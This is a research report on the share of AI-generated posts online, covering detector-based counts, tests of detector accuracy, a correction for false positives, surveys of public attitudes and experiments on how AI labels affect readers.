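Sun and colleagues ran their classifier on about 2.4 million Medium articles, Quora answers and Reddit comments, month by month. In January 2022, it attributed about 2% of the Medium and Quora texts to AI. The shares began to climb steeply in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, and by October 2024 they had reached 37% on Medium and 39% on Quora. Reddit's share rose only from 1.3% to 2.5% by July 2024, when its data end.

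The Medium figure for 2024 is higher than Pangram's for 2026, but this is weak evidence of a decline. Sun and colleagues collected articles whether or not anyone read them, while Pangram counted only what its users saw, and readers may seldom come across the articles with the least substance. Sun and colleagues also trained their classifier to treat human articles polished by a model as AI text, so their 37% includes much text that this report counts as AI-assisted rather than AI-generated.

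Pew's study covers web pages rather than social media. Bestvater and colleagues took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web made between 2021 and 2026, and checked them with EditLens, the openly available detector also used in the LinkedIn engagement study. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Many of the pages sampled that month were years old, and the share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, so the 35% applies to a small and probably unrepresentative part of the web. About one in ten pages on commercial sites had AI text, compared with about one in a hundred on university and government sites.

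According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the marketing agency Graphite found that about half of new articles, blog posts and listicles were mainly AI-generated, a share that had been level for more than a year. The share Pew measured was still rising. Both results can be right, because Graphite looked only at articles, which people have a commercial reason to mass-produce, while Pew's snapshots include old pages that newer ones gradually replace. Neither result is much evidence about social media feeds. Pew's snapshots leave out most pages that require a login, and much of social media does.

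### Independent tests of the detectors

Pangram says its detector wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. GPTZero claims fewer than one in 50,000 for the version it launched in 2026, and offers $1,000 to the first person who finds a 750-word human text from 2020 or earlier that its detector labels as AI. These claims are about long texts. GPTZero's bounty page specifies "essay-length" texts, and even the smaller prize requires 300 words, which is longer than most posts.

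Jabarian and Imas, who declared no financial interest in the detectors, ran one of the most thorough independent tests. They took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, in six genres from news to restaurant reviews, and had four models each write a counterpart to every passage. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.75% of the human passages in any genre. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% overall and 2.4% of Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words and were the test's closest match to ordinary posts. A free detector based on an older model wrongly flagged between 31% and 78%. With thresholds set for each genre, Pangram missed at most 2% of any model's texts in any genre, and GPTZero at most 7%.

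The researchers also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites AI text to escape detection. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres.

Epoch AI's test used newer detectors and newer models. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by bloggers, short-story writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly all the text a model wrote from a simple request. When the researchers showed the model five samples of an author's work and asked it to imitate the style, Pangram missed 10% of the results, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Most of the imitations Pangram missed were scientific prose, and it missed only 4% of the imitation blog posts.

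These results make it hard to dismiss the better detectors as guesswork, but the tests are too small to confirm the vendors' claims. A detector that wrongly flagged one human text in 170, more than 50 times the rate Pangram claims, would still make no mistakes on 495 human texts about one time in 20. The difference between those error rates matters a great deal to a person accused of using AI. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reported on writers who say that detectors wrongly flagged work they had submitted to editors. The difference matters much less for counting posts.

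### Correcting for the mistakes

The share of posts that a detector flags has two parts. One is AI text that it correctly catches, and the other is human text that it wrongly flags. Call the share of AI texts it catches its sensitivity. Then

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share),

and solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate).

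Using the formula requires knowing how often the detector is wrong about the kind of text in question. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, the LinkedIn engagement study, provides an unusually good check. It used EditLens, which sorts texts into four classes from human-written to AI-generated, to score 995,629 posts from 2025 and 2026 and 109,355 posts published between 2012 and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. EditLens put 23.16% of the recent posts in the AI-generated class. It also put 6.56% of the old posts there, and almost all of those must be mistakes.

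If EditLens detects every AI-generated post, the true share for 2025–26 is (23.16 − 6.56) / (100 − 6.56), or about 18%. In that case, 54 of every 1,000 posts would be human posts that EditLens classed as AI-generated, almost a quarter of the posts in that class. If EditLens detects 90% of AI-generated posts, the true share is about 20%, and if it detects only 60%, the share is about 31%.

Applying the same correction to the other counts gives the following estimates. The 2% rate assumed for Pangram is deliberately harsh, far above what either independent test found on texts longer than 50 words.

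| Count | Flagged | False positive rate assumed | True share if it catches all AI text | If it catches 90% | If it catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens, LinkedIn, 2025–26 | 23.2% | 6.56% | 18% | 20% | 31% |
| Pangram, five platforms, 2026 | 13.8% | 0.01% | 14% | 15% | 23% |
| Pangram, harsh assumption | 13.8% | 2% | 12% | 13% | 20% |
| GPTZero, five platforms, 2026 | 18% | 0.7% | 17% | 19% | 29% |
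| Sun and colleagues, Medium, October 2024 | 37.0% | 1.82% | 36% | 40% | 61% |
| Sun and colleagues, Reddit, July 2024 | 2.45% | 1.70% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

False positives make little difference to the large counts. Raising Pangram's false positive rate from one in 10,000 to one in 50 lowers the estimate by only two percentage points. Missed AI text matters more, because it makes the true share higher than the estimate. The independent tests suggest that commercial detectors catch well over 60% of AI text, unless many people use tools like StealthGPT.

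Where AI text is rare, a detector's false positives can outnumber its correct flags. About two in three of the Reddit comments that Sun and colleagues' classifier flagged were probably written by people. On a forum like that, a flag from such a detector does not prove that a particular comment is AI-generated.

Errors of the size found in the tests cannot explain why Originality.ai's figure of 81% is so much higher than the others. Even if its detector wrongly flagged 10% of human posts, as it did with fiction in Epoch AI's test, the true share would be at least 79%. The difference must come mostly from the choice of posts and from what the company counts as "Likely AI", unless the detector makes many more mistakes on LinkedIn posts than on other writing.

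EditLens seems to be less accurate on LinkedIn posts than on the rest of the web. Pew counted a page as showing signs of AI if its EditLens score was 0.2 or more, and about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT scored that high. The average LinkedIn post from before ChatGPT scored 0.39. People on LinkedIn may always have written somewhat like chatbots, but the LinkedIn team also ran a compressed version of the model, which may have raised the scores. A false positive rate for one kind of text is a poor guide to the rate for another.

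The correction for LinkedIn also assumes that EditLens mislabels recent human posts as often as old ones. If people have picked up habits from the AI text they read, it will mislabel recent posts more often. With a false positive rate of 10% instead of 6.56%, and a sensitivity of 90%, the estimate falls from 20% to 16%. The old and new posts also came from different data providers. The team found many of the recent ones through people who had commented on or reacted to them, so the sample probably favours posts that got noticed.

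### What nobody has counted

AI-assisted text is much harder to count than AI-generated text. EditLens put more than half of the pre-ChatGPT posts in its two middle classes, which are meant for AI-edited text, so those classes can't be used to measure AI assistance on LinkedIn. Pangram classified 23% of the long-form articles on X as a mixture of human and AI writing. That figure may be more reliable, but no detector can determine whether the author or the model supplied the ideas.

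None of these counts includes Instagram, TikTok or Threads, and only GPTZero's includes Facebook. A Rutgers University study is recruiting people to have the posts in their X and LinkedIn feeds checked for AI-generated text, which should give a sample that no vendor collected. But its browser extension sends the text to Pangram, so the study will not provide an independent check on the detector.

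The biggest gap in these studies is short text. Pangram and the LinkedIn team left out everything under 50 words, and Originality.ai left out everything under 100. The LinkedIn team's cutoff removed 29% of the recent posts and 47% of the old ones, and comments are usually shorter than posts. Pangram classified 98.1% of the longer Reddit replies it checked as human. On LinkedIn, top-level posts were 1.35 times as likely as comments to be AI-generated, but PPC Land notes that comments were slightly more likely to be when Pangram compared texts of the same length. If that also holds below 50 words, LinkedIn's comments may contain a lot of uncounted AI text.

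Detectors do better than chance on short texts, but their false positive rates are too high for counting something rare. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 160 human passages of under 50 words, and Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the Amazon reviews among them and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 short comments are AI-generated and that Pangram catches them all. At a false positive rate of 1.9%, it will also flag about 19 comments by people, so nearly half of its flags will be wrong. Someone who assumes that the rate is 1% will conclude from the 39 flagged comments that 29 of the 1,000 are AI-generated. A better estimate would require knowing the rate for short comments on that platform to within a fraction of a percentage point, which would take many thousands of old comments. Until someone does that work, a thread made up mostly of automated 20-word replies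 would not show up in the Pangram, LinkedIn or Originality.ai figures at all.

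## What people say in surveys

Detectors can measure how much AI text people come across, but not whether they mind it. In March 2026 the research and advisory company Gartner asked 307 U.S. consumers a related question, whether they agreed that generative AI had made the quality of available content worse. Gartner's *49% of U.S. Consumers Say GenAI Has Made Content Quality Worse* (2026) reports that 49% agreed, as did 57% of younger consumers, including millennials and Generation Z.

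The survey covered only 307 people, so its margin of error is almost six points either way, and it is unclear whether most American consumers would agree. Gartner also gave no figures for people who disagreed or had no opinion, so the other 51% may think that AI has improved content, or may never have thought about it. If younger consumers made up half the sample, only about 41% of the older ones agreed. That would be a large difference by age, though the estimate is imprecise.

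The word "content" is a bigger problem because it covers advertisements, search results and videos as well as posts. Even respondents who were thinking of posts may have meant different things by "worse", such as lower average quality or fewer good posts.

Surveys about written posts in particular seem to be rare. None of the main questions from Gartner, Pew Research Center, the polling company Verasight or the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, is specifically about them. People's opinions of AI text in their feeds have to be inferred from answers about news, speeches or "content".

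### Wanting to know, and being able to tell

The best evidence that people want to know whether AI made something comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), a survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. When asked how important it was to them to be able to tell whether AI or people had made "pictures, video and text", 76% chose "extremely" or "very important", and only 6% chose "not too" or "not at all important". Only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could tell, while 35% were somewhat confident and 53% were not too or not at all confident.

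A few weeks later, Verasight asked 1,509 American adults how confident they were that they could tell whether "content (text, images, or video)" was AI-generated. Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reports that 57% were at least somewhat confident. Pew Research Center (2025) had concluded from its own survey that many Americans don't trust their ability to spot such content.

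The two results are closer than the summaries suggest. If Pew's answers are counted the way Verasight counted its own, the share in Pew's survey is 47%. The remaining ten-point gap is too large to be chance, but the two companies offered different answer choices. Pew's scale ran from "extremely" to "not at all confident" and had no "not sure" option, which 10% of Verasight's respondents chose. The results differ mostly because of whether people who are "somewhat confident" are counted as feeling able to spot AI content.

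Neither company tested whether people could tell AI-generated posts from human ones. Joos and colleagues did, using LinkedIn-style posts, and their participants were right about half the time, so the respondents in both surveys who doubted their ability seem to have judged it more accurately.

Wanting to know whether a post is AI-generated is also different from wanting to avoid it. Some people may want a label so they can skip the post, and others so they can check its facts. Pew asked about pictures, video and text together, so many people may have been thinking of faked videos rather than LinkedIn posts. In the same survey, Pew asked 1,515 adults who rated AI's risks to society as high for their main reason, and 11% cited the difficulty of telling what is real, a category that included deepfakes.

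The results Pew published from its next AI survey, in February 2026, do not include either question, so there is no trend data for them.

### Finding out afterwards

Pew also asked people to imagine that they had enjoyed or benefited from something and later learned that it came from AI. Pew gave each scenario to about half of the sample. In one, the respondent reads an article on a news website they visit often, feels they learned a lot, and then finds out that AI wrote it. The table gives the percentage results for this scenario and four others.

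| What AI turned out to have done | Reaction more positive | Reaction more negative | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written a candidate's speech | 3 | 71 | 25 |
| Written a news article | 7 | 56 | 36 |
| Made a painting | 3 | 49 | 48 |
| Answered a customer service chat | 6 | 41 | 53 |
| Created a song | 3 | 38 | 58 |

The other two scenarios were about a doctor's treatment and a loan decision. People leaned negative in all seven, though many said their views would not change (Kennedy, 2025, *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*).

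The answers in the table fit the argument that people care about who is speaking. Respondents can't be complaining that AI wasted their time, because in each scenario they have already got something good out of the speech, article or song. They objected most to the use of AI for a candidate's speech, which voters expect to express what the candidate believes. They objected least to the song, which most of them would apparently judge by how it sounds.

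However, Pew asked about a different reaction each time. The speech question was about the candidate, the article question was about confidence in what the reader had learned, and the song question was about liking the song. Someone could think less of a candidate for using AI and still think the speech was good. A reader who cares only about accuracy might reasonably lose some confidence in an article after learning that AI wrote it, if they think AI makes more mistakes than journalists.

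Pew also didn't compare AI with human help. Budd defended AI writing by arguing that few people mind Obama's use of a speechwriter. Without a question about a candidate whose staff wrote the speech, we can't tell how many of the 71% object to AI and how many object to any ghostwriter.

### Comfort with AI-made news

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Denmark, Norway, Finland, Japan, Australia and Argentina. According to a researcher's published notes on the report, fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each country between 14 August and 28 September 2026. On average, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 19% with AI-made news that had some human oversight, and 67% with news made by people.

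People in all nine countries preferred news with human involvement and were especially uncomfortable with AI-made commentary and opinion (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). This also fits the argument about who is speaking, since an opinion column is supposed to express a person's views.

If people mainly wanted somebody to answer for the text, human oversight should have made them much more comfortable, but it added only seven points. People may doubt that the checking happens. NewscastStudio's *Public use of generative AI grows* (2025) reported that only a third of respondents in the institute's 2025 survey believed journalists regularly check AI output before publishing it. "Some oversight" is also vaguer than a named editor who takes responsibility.

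Many people seem to be comfortable with human-made news that they don't much trust. The institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, a separate survey covering different countries, found that only 37% of people trust the news, the lowest level since 2015, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). People's discomfort with AI news may therefore have less to do with accuracy than it appears to.

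Comfort with AI-made news has hardly changed as people have become used to AI. *Journalism in the age of AI* (Fiedorek, 2025) reports that 12% also accepted news made solely by AI in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered six of the nine countries. Over the following year, weekly use of tools such as ChatGPT in those six countries rose from 34% to 51%. If people objected to AI news mainly because they had never tried AI, or because early models were poor, comfort should have risen. But readers may not know which articles AI wrote, so they may not have noticed any improvement.

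Pew has found a similar plateau on a broader question. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% in the summer of 2023. It was still 50% in June 2025.

### Differences between users and non-users

The Reuters Institute found that the heaviest users of AI are much more optimistic about it than people who never use it. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026), who co-wrote the Reuters Institute's report, says that 72% of those who used AI to get news trusted the answers. The *Digital News Report 2026* found a lower figure, 44% of active users, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Both figures leave out people who tried AI for news and gave up because they didn't trust it.

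Using AI does not necessarily make people like AI-made content. Younger people use AI more, yet Gartner's younger respondents were more likely to say that AI had made content worse. Younger people may see more AI content, or people may find a chatbot useful but dislike what others publish with one. Unlike someone who asks ChatGPT a question, the reader of a stranger's post did not choose the topic and may not know that a machine wrote it.

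Understanding AI better does not seem to make people friendlier towards it. The Reuters Institute gave survey respondents a true-or-false test about AI. Among people equally aware of AI, those who scored higher used and trusted it slightly less. According to the notes on the report, this is because they know its limitations.

National differences are harder to interpret. In 2025, people in Japan and Argentina were generally more optimistic about AI's effect on society than people in the United Kingdom and the United States, but someone could be hopeful about AI in medicine and still be tired of AI posts.

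### What people say they do

None of these surveys measures how many people scroll past AI posts, unfollow accounts that publish them, or use a platform less because of them. The closest is a Gartner survey of 1,539 American consumers in October 2025, in which half said they would prefer to do business with brands that do not use generative AI in messages, advertising and other content for consumers (*50% of Consumers Prefer Brands That Avoid Using GenAI in Consumer-Facing Content*, 2026). The question was about companies, and Gartner did not ask whether anyone had switched brands.

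People mostly report reading more AI text. In February 2026, 60% of the 5,119 American adults in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) said they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 30% said they did not. Across the Reuters Institute's nine countries, 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Those who did so reported using news sites less, and search engines less still. The main attraction was speed and ease, mentioned by 64%, while only 21% said AI was more reliable than other sources.

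This is consistent with the low comfort with AI-made news, because a summary saves the reader time, while an AI-written post usually saves time only for its author. But people who say they are uncomfortable with AI text in one place may read a good deal of it in another.

### The text people have in mind

People's opinions of AI text depend on which posts they think are AI-generated. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 24% had seen a label in the past week stating that content was made with AI, so most respondents had to guess. Suppose that 18 of the 100 posts someone scrolls past are AI-generated, roughly GPTZero's estimate, and that they recognise only the five clumsiest. They will judge AI posts by those five and assume that people wrote the other 13. They may also mistake some dull human posts for AI. Both mistakes would make AI text seem worse than it is.

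Many people may not think of text when a survey asks about "AI content". In February 2026, Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 7% named images and videos, 2% social media, and 1% writing and editing. The question was about AI in general, but the answers suggest that people who hear "AI content" are more likely to picture a fake photograph or a conversation with ChatGPT than a post that a neighbour polished with AI.

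Survey respondents can also express disapproval without acting on it. Someone who says they prefer brands that avoid AI does not have to pay more for one, and someone who objects to AI posts does not have to stop reading them. A click on LinkedIn's slop button is at least a reaction to a particular post. A survey could get closer to behaviour by asking what people did with the last post they thought AI had written, such as finishing it, hiding it or unfollowing the author. The answers would still depend on people's memory and on whether they had identified the post correctly.

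## Experiments that tell readers a text is by AI

In a label experiment, everyone reads the same text, and researchers tell a random half that AI wrote it. Survey respondents, by contrast, have to imagine an AI-written post, and each imagines a different one. Suppose 200 people read a post about a town's bus cuts and score it out of ten, and 100 of them, chosen at random, see an AI label above it. Because the choice was random, the two groups should be about equally fussy, tired and interested in buses. If the group that saw the label gives the post an average of 5.5 and the other group gives it 6, the label probably caused the difference. The more people take part, the less likely it is that the difference is due to chance.

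That half-point is the effect of believing that AI wrote the post. Both groups read the same post, so the difference doesn't measure whether AI writes good ones. Its size also depends on who the other group thinks wrote the post. Readers who see no label usually assume a person did, but some researchers name an author, and switching the credit from an admired novelist to ChatGPT is a bigger change than switching it from a stranger.

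Most label experiments record opinions, such as ratings of quality, but a few record behavior, such as how long people read or what they give up to keep reading. The behavioral results look quite different.

### What readers rate and what they pay for

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured both in one experiment. In December 2024 they recruited 654 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Everyone read a short biography of Jason Brown, an acclaimed author, and then part of a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, which GPT-4 had written in Brown's style. Half also saw a notice that ChatGPT had written the story, with a picture of a robot typing. The researchers let the others believe that Brown had written it.

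The researchers stopped the story just as the professor began to answer a student's email, and asked participants what they would give up to read the ending. Participants could offer any part of a 50-cent bonus, and up to six minutes of copying out text. To get honest answers, the researchers used a standard method from economics. The participant names the highest price they would pay, and a computer draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the offer, the participant pays the drawn price and reads the ending. Otherwise they pay nothing and don't read it. Someone who thinks the ending is worth 20 cents does best to offer exactly 20. If they offered 10 and the price came out at 15, they would miss an ending they wanted, and if they offered 30, they might have to pay 25.

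Participants also rated the story on seven criteria, such as whether the narrator sounded authentic and whether a top literary journal should publish it. People who thought ChatGPT had written it gave it a combined rating 0.28 standard deviations lower, so their average rating would rank about 39th from the bottom among 100 ratings from the other group. The gap was largest for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere.

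The two groups made nearly the same offers, with averages that differed by 0.2 cents, or 1.1%, and by 0.04 minutes of work. Those who saw the AI notice spent about 2% less time reading, which could easily be due to chance. Nobody knew that the researchers were timing them.

Afterwards, Abel and Johnson asked people who had been told the author was AI whether they would have offered a different amount for a human author, and asked those who thought Brown was the author the same question about AI. About 37% said they would pay more for human writing, mostly because they find it more meaningful or care about writers' livelihoods. Among these people, being told the text was by AI lowered ratings by half a standard deviation and reading time by 0.2 standard deviations. It made almost no difference to the money and work they offered, so they were apparently wrong that they would pay more for a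 human author.

The AI notice may have lowered what people offered for the story's ending by as much as their lower ratings implied, because the experiment would probably have missed a fall that small. People who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. If the notice had lowered offers in proportion to ratings, they would have fallen by about 1.3 cents, or 7% of the average offer of 18 cents. The experiment could rule out only a fall of more than 0.18 standard deviations, which the published figures suggest is about 2.6 cents.

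Some evidence suggests that the two groups also read the story differently. People who saw the AI notice were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who had said a particular line. They were also 8.5 points more likely to expect that the professor would use AI for his own writing and be happier with the result. A label can therefore change how people interpret the story as well as how they rate it. Because the story was about AI, being told that ChatGPT had written it may have made it more interesting.

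Other researchers have repeatedly found that ratings fall when readers think a text is by AI. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, initially reported that disclosure made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories and lowered them only for emotional poems in the first person. By June 2024 they had run 16 experiments with 27,491 people. The Journal of Experimental Psychology: General published the resulting paper, which Dolan (2026) describes in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. In most of the experiments, everyone read something ChatGPT had written, and a random half thought a person had written it. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* puts the average fall in ratings at 6.2%, or about 0.3 of a point for a story that would otherwise score 5 out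 of 7.

The fall in ratings is small, but Raj and colleagues could not find a reliable way to remove it. They tried poems and prose, happy and sad pieces, and stories about aliens, animals and robots. They asked some readers to judge a text as art and others to judge its coherence. They also had people read articles about how capable AI is, and gave the AI a name and a gender. Readers who learned that a person had used AI as a tool marked the story down as much as readers who thought AI had written it alone, so people who disclose AI help can expect lower ratings, at least in fiction.

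These participants rated the text after reading it, so they did not need the label as a clue to its quality. Readers who judged only the words would have given both versions the same score. Raj and colleagues found that perceived authenticity best accounted for the lower ratings, and that perceived effort also accounted for them in several experiments. This fits the arguments that readers care about effort and about who is speaking, but it is weaker evidence than the effect of the labels, because the researchers assigned labels at random but not opinions about authenticity. Someone who dislikes AI fiction may mark a story down on every question.

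They also measured behaviour in one experiment, in which 864 people could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece. The AI label made no detectable difference to how many did. But the label did not lower readers' ratings of the story's appeal in that experiment either, except when the researchers had made the AI seem human, so the experiment is only weak support for Abel and Johnson's result.

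### News, headlines and arguments

*Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people wanted to read more after learning that AI was involved. The researchers recruited 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland in May 2024. Each person read two excerpts of up to 150 words from articles on Swiss politics. One group read articles from the website of SRF, the public broadcaster. Another read the same articles rewritten by ChatGPT, and a third read articles that ChatGPT had written from only the headline and opening lines. People rated the articles before the researchers told them how the articles were produced.

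The three groups rated the excerpts almost equally for expertise, readability and credibility. But after learning about the AI, people in the two AI groups were more willing than the SRF group to read the rest of the articles. On a five-point scale, their average was 0.57 points higher for the rewritten articles and 0.70 higher for those ChatGPT had written from the headline (0.53 and 0.61 standard deviations). The average person in either AI group would therefore rank above about 70 of every 100 people in the SRF group. Disclosure had no detectable effect on whether people expected to read AI-generated news in the future.

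The groups read different texts, so this was not a pure test of a label. ChatGPT's excerpts might have stopped at a more tantalising point. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since willingness rose about as much for the close rewrites as for the articles written almost from scratch, and readers had rated all three kinds the same. Gilardi and colleagues think that people were curious. They had just judged an article to be decent journalism, discovered that ChatGPT was involved, and may have wanted to look again for signs of it. If so, we can learn little from the result about how people would react to the tenth AI-written article of the day. The researchers also asked only whether people would continue reading, and didn't give them the rest of an article to see if they did.

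Altay and Gilardi found in 2024 that labelling headlines as AI-generated made people trust them less, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because people assumed AI had done all the work. A reader may therefore take a notice that AI corrected a text's grammar to mean that AI wrote the whole text. Platforms' labels can be just as vague. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* noted that Meta's "AI info" tag did not show whether AI had made an entire picture or only improved the sky.

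Social media posts are often arguments, and readers may react to them differently than to stories. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) reported that disclosing AI help affected rankings of argumentative writing more than rankings of creative writing. The paper's explanation is that the models struggled to produce original plots and characters, so AI-generated passages did not make the best stories much better even when readers weren't told about them. Disclosure therefore had less of an advantage to remove. The study used models from 2024 or earlier, so the difference may have shrunk since.

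### Labels on social media posts

The largest study of AI labels on social media is about TikTok, where most posts are videos. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared responses to posts before and after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content. According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, the data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and disclosure reduced likes by 7% to 8%. A combined measure that included comments and shares fell by about 7%.

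These reactions come from people who were scrolling for their own reasons, which is a big advantage over a survey. But TikTok did not assign the labels at random. Creators may have changed what they posted once they had to disclose AI, and those who followed the rule may differ from those who ignored it. A post can also lose likes because the platform shows it to fewer people, even if each viewer is just as likely to like it.

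Carney and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, in which they controlled who saw a label. The final version of the paper has eight, all preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans before collecting the data. According to the abstract, labels reduced engagement there too. The researchers attribute this to a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided bond a viewer feels with a creator who doesn't know them. People felt less connected partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. In Science Says' summary, people thought creators who disclosed AI had put in 15.6% less effort, and felt 14.5% less connected to them. The researchers found no evidence that the drop in engagement came from doubts about quality or a general dislike of AI.

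If effort is the reason, people should mind less when they know that the creator worked hard. In the experiments, the penalty did disappear when the disclosure named a tool that seemed to take skill, such as Photoshop's Neural Filters. This is the best evidence so far for the effort argument behind "ai;dr", although it comes from visual posts. People can see that editing a video with a complicated program takes work, but someone who spends an hour revising a chatbot's paragraph would have to tell readers so, and they might not believe it.

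Other researchers have tested whether the kind of post matters. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, showed Instagram profiles to 325 people in one experiment and 371 in another. The profiles contained visual posts that the researchers had labelled as made by a person, enhanced by AI or generated by AI. Some posts were emotional, as when a travel influencer shares a sunset, and others were informative, such as an explanation of a product feature. People reported feeling less engaged by the posts with AI labels, and less willing to like or share them. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article on Copenhagen Business School's website, gives the approximate falls in emotional engagement, compared with posts labelled as made by a person:

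| Type of post | Label: AI-enhanced | Label: AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 24 percentage points | 46 percentage points |
| Informative | 13 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

The penalty was about twice as large for AI-generated posts as for AI-enhanced ones, and nearly twice as large for emotional posts as for informative ones. Showing the label after the post reduced the penalty by about 13 points for AI-enhanced posts but did not help AI-generated ones. Wessel suggests that people may feel deceived when they find out late that a machine made the whole post.

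The argument about who is speaking predicts the difference between emotional and informative posts. A sunset post is partly about the influencer's own evening, which AI can't have had, while a product feature works the same way whoever explains it. The result for AI-enhanced posts is harder to reconcile with Raj and colleagues' finding that readers marked down a story just as much when a person had used AI as a tool. The wording may explain the difference, since "enhanced" suggests that the person made the post and AI improved it, while someone who uses AI to write a story may have left all the writing to it.

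Labels can also be vague about whether AI was involved. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 760 people watched three short videos in a simulation of TikTok or the Chinese platform Bilibili. The videos had no label, a clear label ("Content generated by AI") or an ambiguous one ("Suspected AI, please verify"). People then rated how much they agreed with statements about avoiding such content, for example "I intend to avoid information from some sources or videos like this".

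In the Bilibili experiment, the average avoidance score was 3.37 out of 7 without a label, 3.67 with the clear label and 4.05 with the ambiguous one. In the TikTok experiment, the ambiguous label raised avoidance by 0.88 standard deviations compared with no label, and the clear label again made no statistically significant difference. Gong and colleagues argue that unresolved doubt is uncomfortable and that scrolling on is the easiest way to end it. People who saw the ambiguous label did report more confusion and discomfort. But that label also asked them to verify the content, and people who came to be entertained may resent that request more than the doubt. A third label that read only "Suspected AI" could have separated the two effects.

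The ambiguous label matters for written posts because a clear one is often impossible. Pasted text carries no digital signature, so unless the author discloses the AI use, the platform would have to rely on a detector's estimate. An honest label would have to say something like "probably AI-generated". Gong and colleagues' results suggest that people would most want to avoid posts with this kind of label. They also found more avoidance when the label did not match how the video had been made, and a detector would sometimes cause such mismatches by flagging human posts.

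One experiment, *Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), did use written posts. GPT-4 wrote eight posts about food and health in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. Each of 433 people rated the credibility of all eight, and the survey software randomly selected which posts carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

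The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of the false ones by about 0.7. Without the notice, people rated the accurate posts about 0.8 points above the false ones, but with it they rated the two about the same. Lin and Zhang suggest that people see AI as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more credible, and as cold, which makes a good explanation less credible. They add that Chinese audiences tend to be more favourable to AI than Western ones.

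The effect on false posts is surprisingly large, and it contradicts earlier experiments in which labels mostly lowered people's opinion of a text. The study used only eight posts on two topics, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The participants also knew that some of the posts were wrong, so they may have searched the notice for hints, as people scrolling through Weibo would not. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about using AI labels to fight misinformation. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels that explain how something was made from labels that warn of harm, and a reader can easily mistake one for the other.

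Some experiments have found that labels inform people without changing how they respond. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people saw AI-generated images with labels of varying detail. They found the more detailed labels more transparent, but the added detail did not change their engagement. The experiment compared AI labels with each other, so it does not show that labelling has no effect. *Labeling Synthetic Content* tested ten label designs on 911 people, using content such as deepfakes. Labels made people more likely to believe that AI had made or edited the content, but how much they trusted a label depended on its design.

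A label can only affect people who notice it. Experimenters put labels where participants will see them, and Lin and Zhang showed theirs in red. Wessel told Sørensen that platforms often make labels easy to overlook, and cited Meta's own figure of about 0.006% of users engaging with its AI labels. That figure understates how many people noticed the labels, because someone can read one without clicking on it. But a label probably has a smaller effect in a real feed than in an experiment that makes it obvious.

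### Why the results disagree

Abel and Johnson's readers rated a story lower when told it was by AI, but offered to pay the same for its ending. The Swiss readers wanted to read more of an article, and TikTok users gave fewer likes. Curiosity can explain the Swiss result but not Abel and Johnson's, since fewer than 1% of their participants said they would pay more for an AI story because they were curious about AI. The label's effect also did not depend on how familiar people were with AI.

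Readers' curiosity about AI text should also fade. Raj and colleagues ran their first experiments within months of ChatGPT's release, and they offer fading novelty as one explanation for their changing results. The Swiss experiment dates from May 2024, and many more people use chatbots now. A reader who sees several AI posts every day probably isn't excited to find another.

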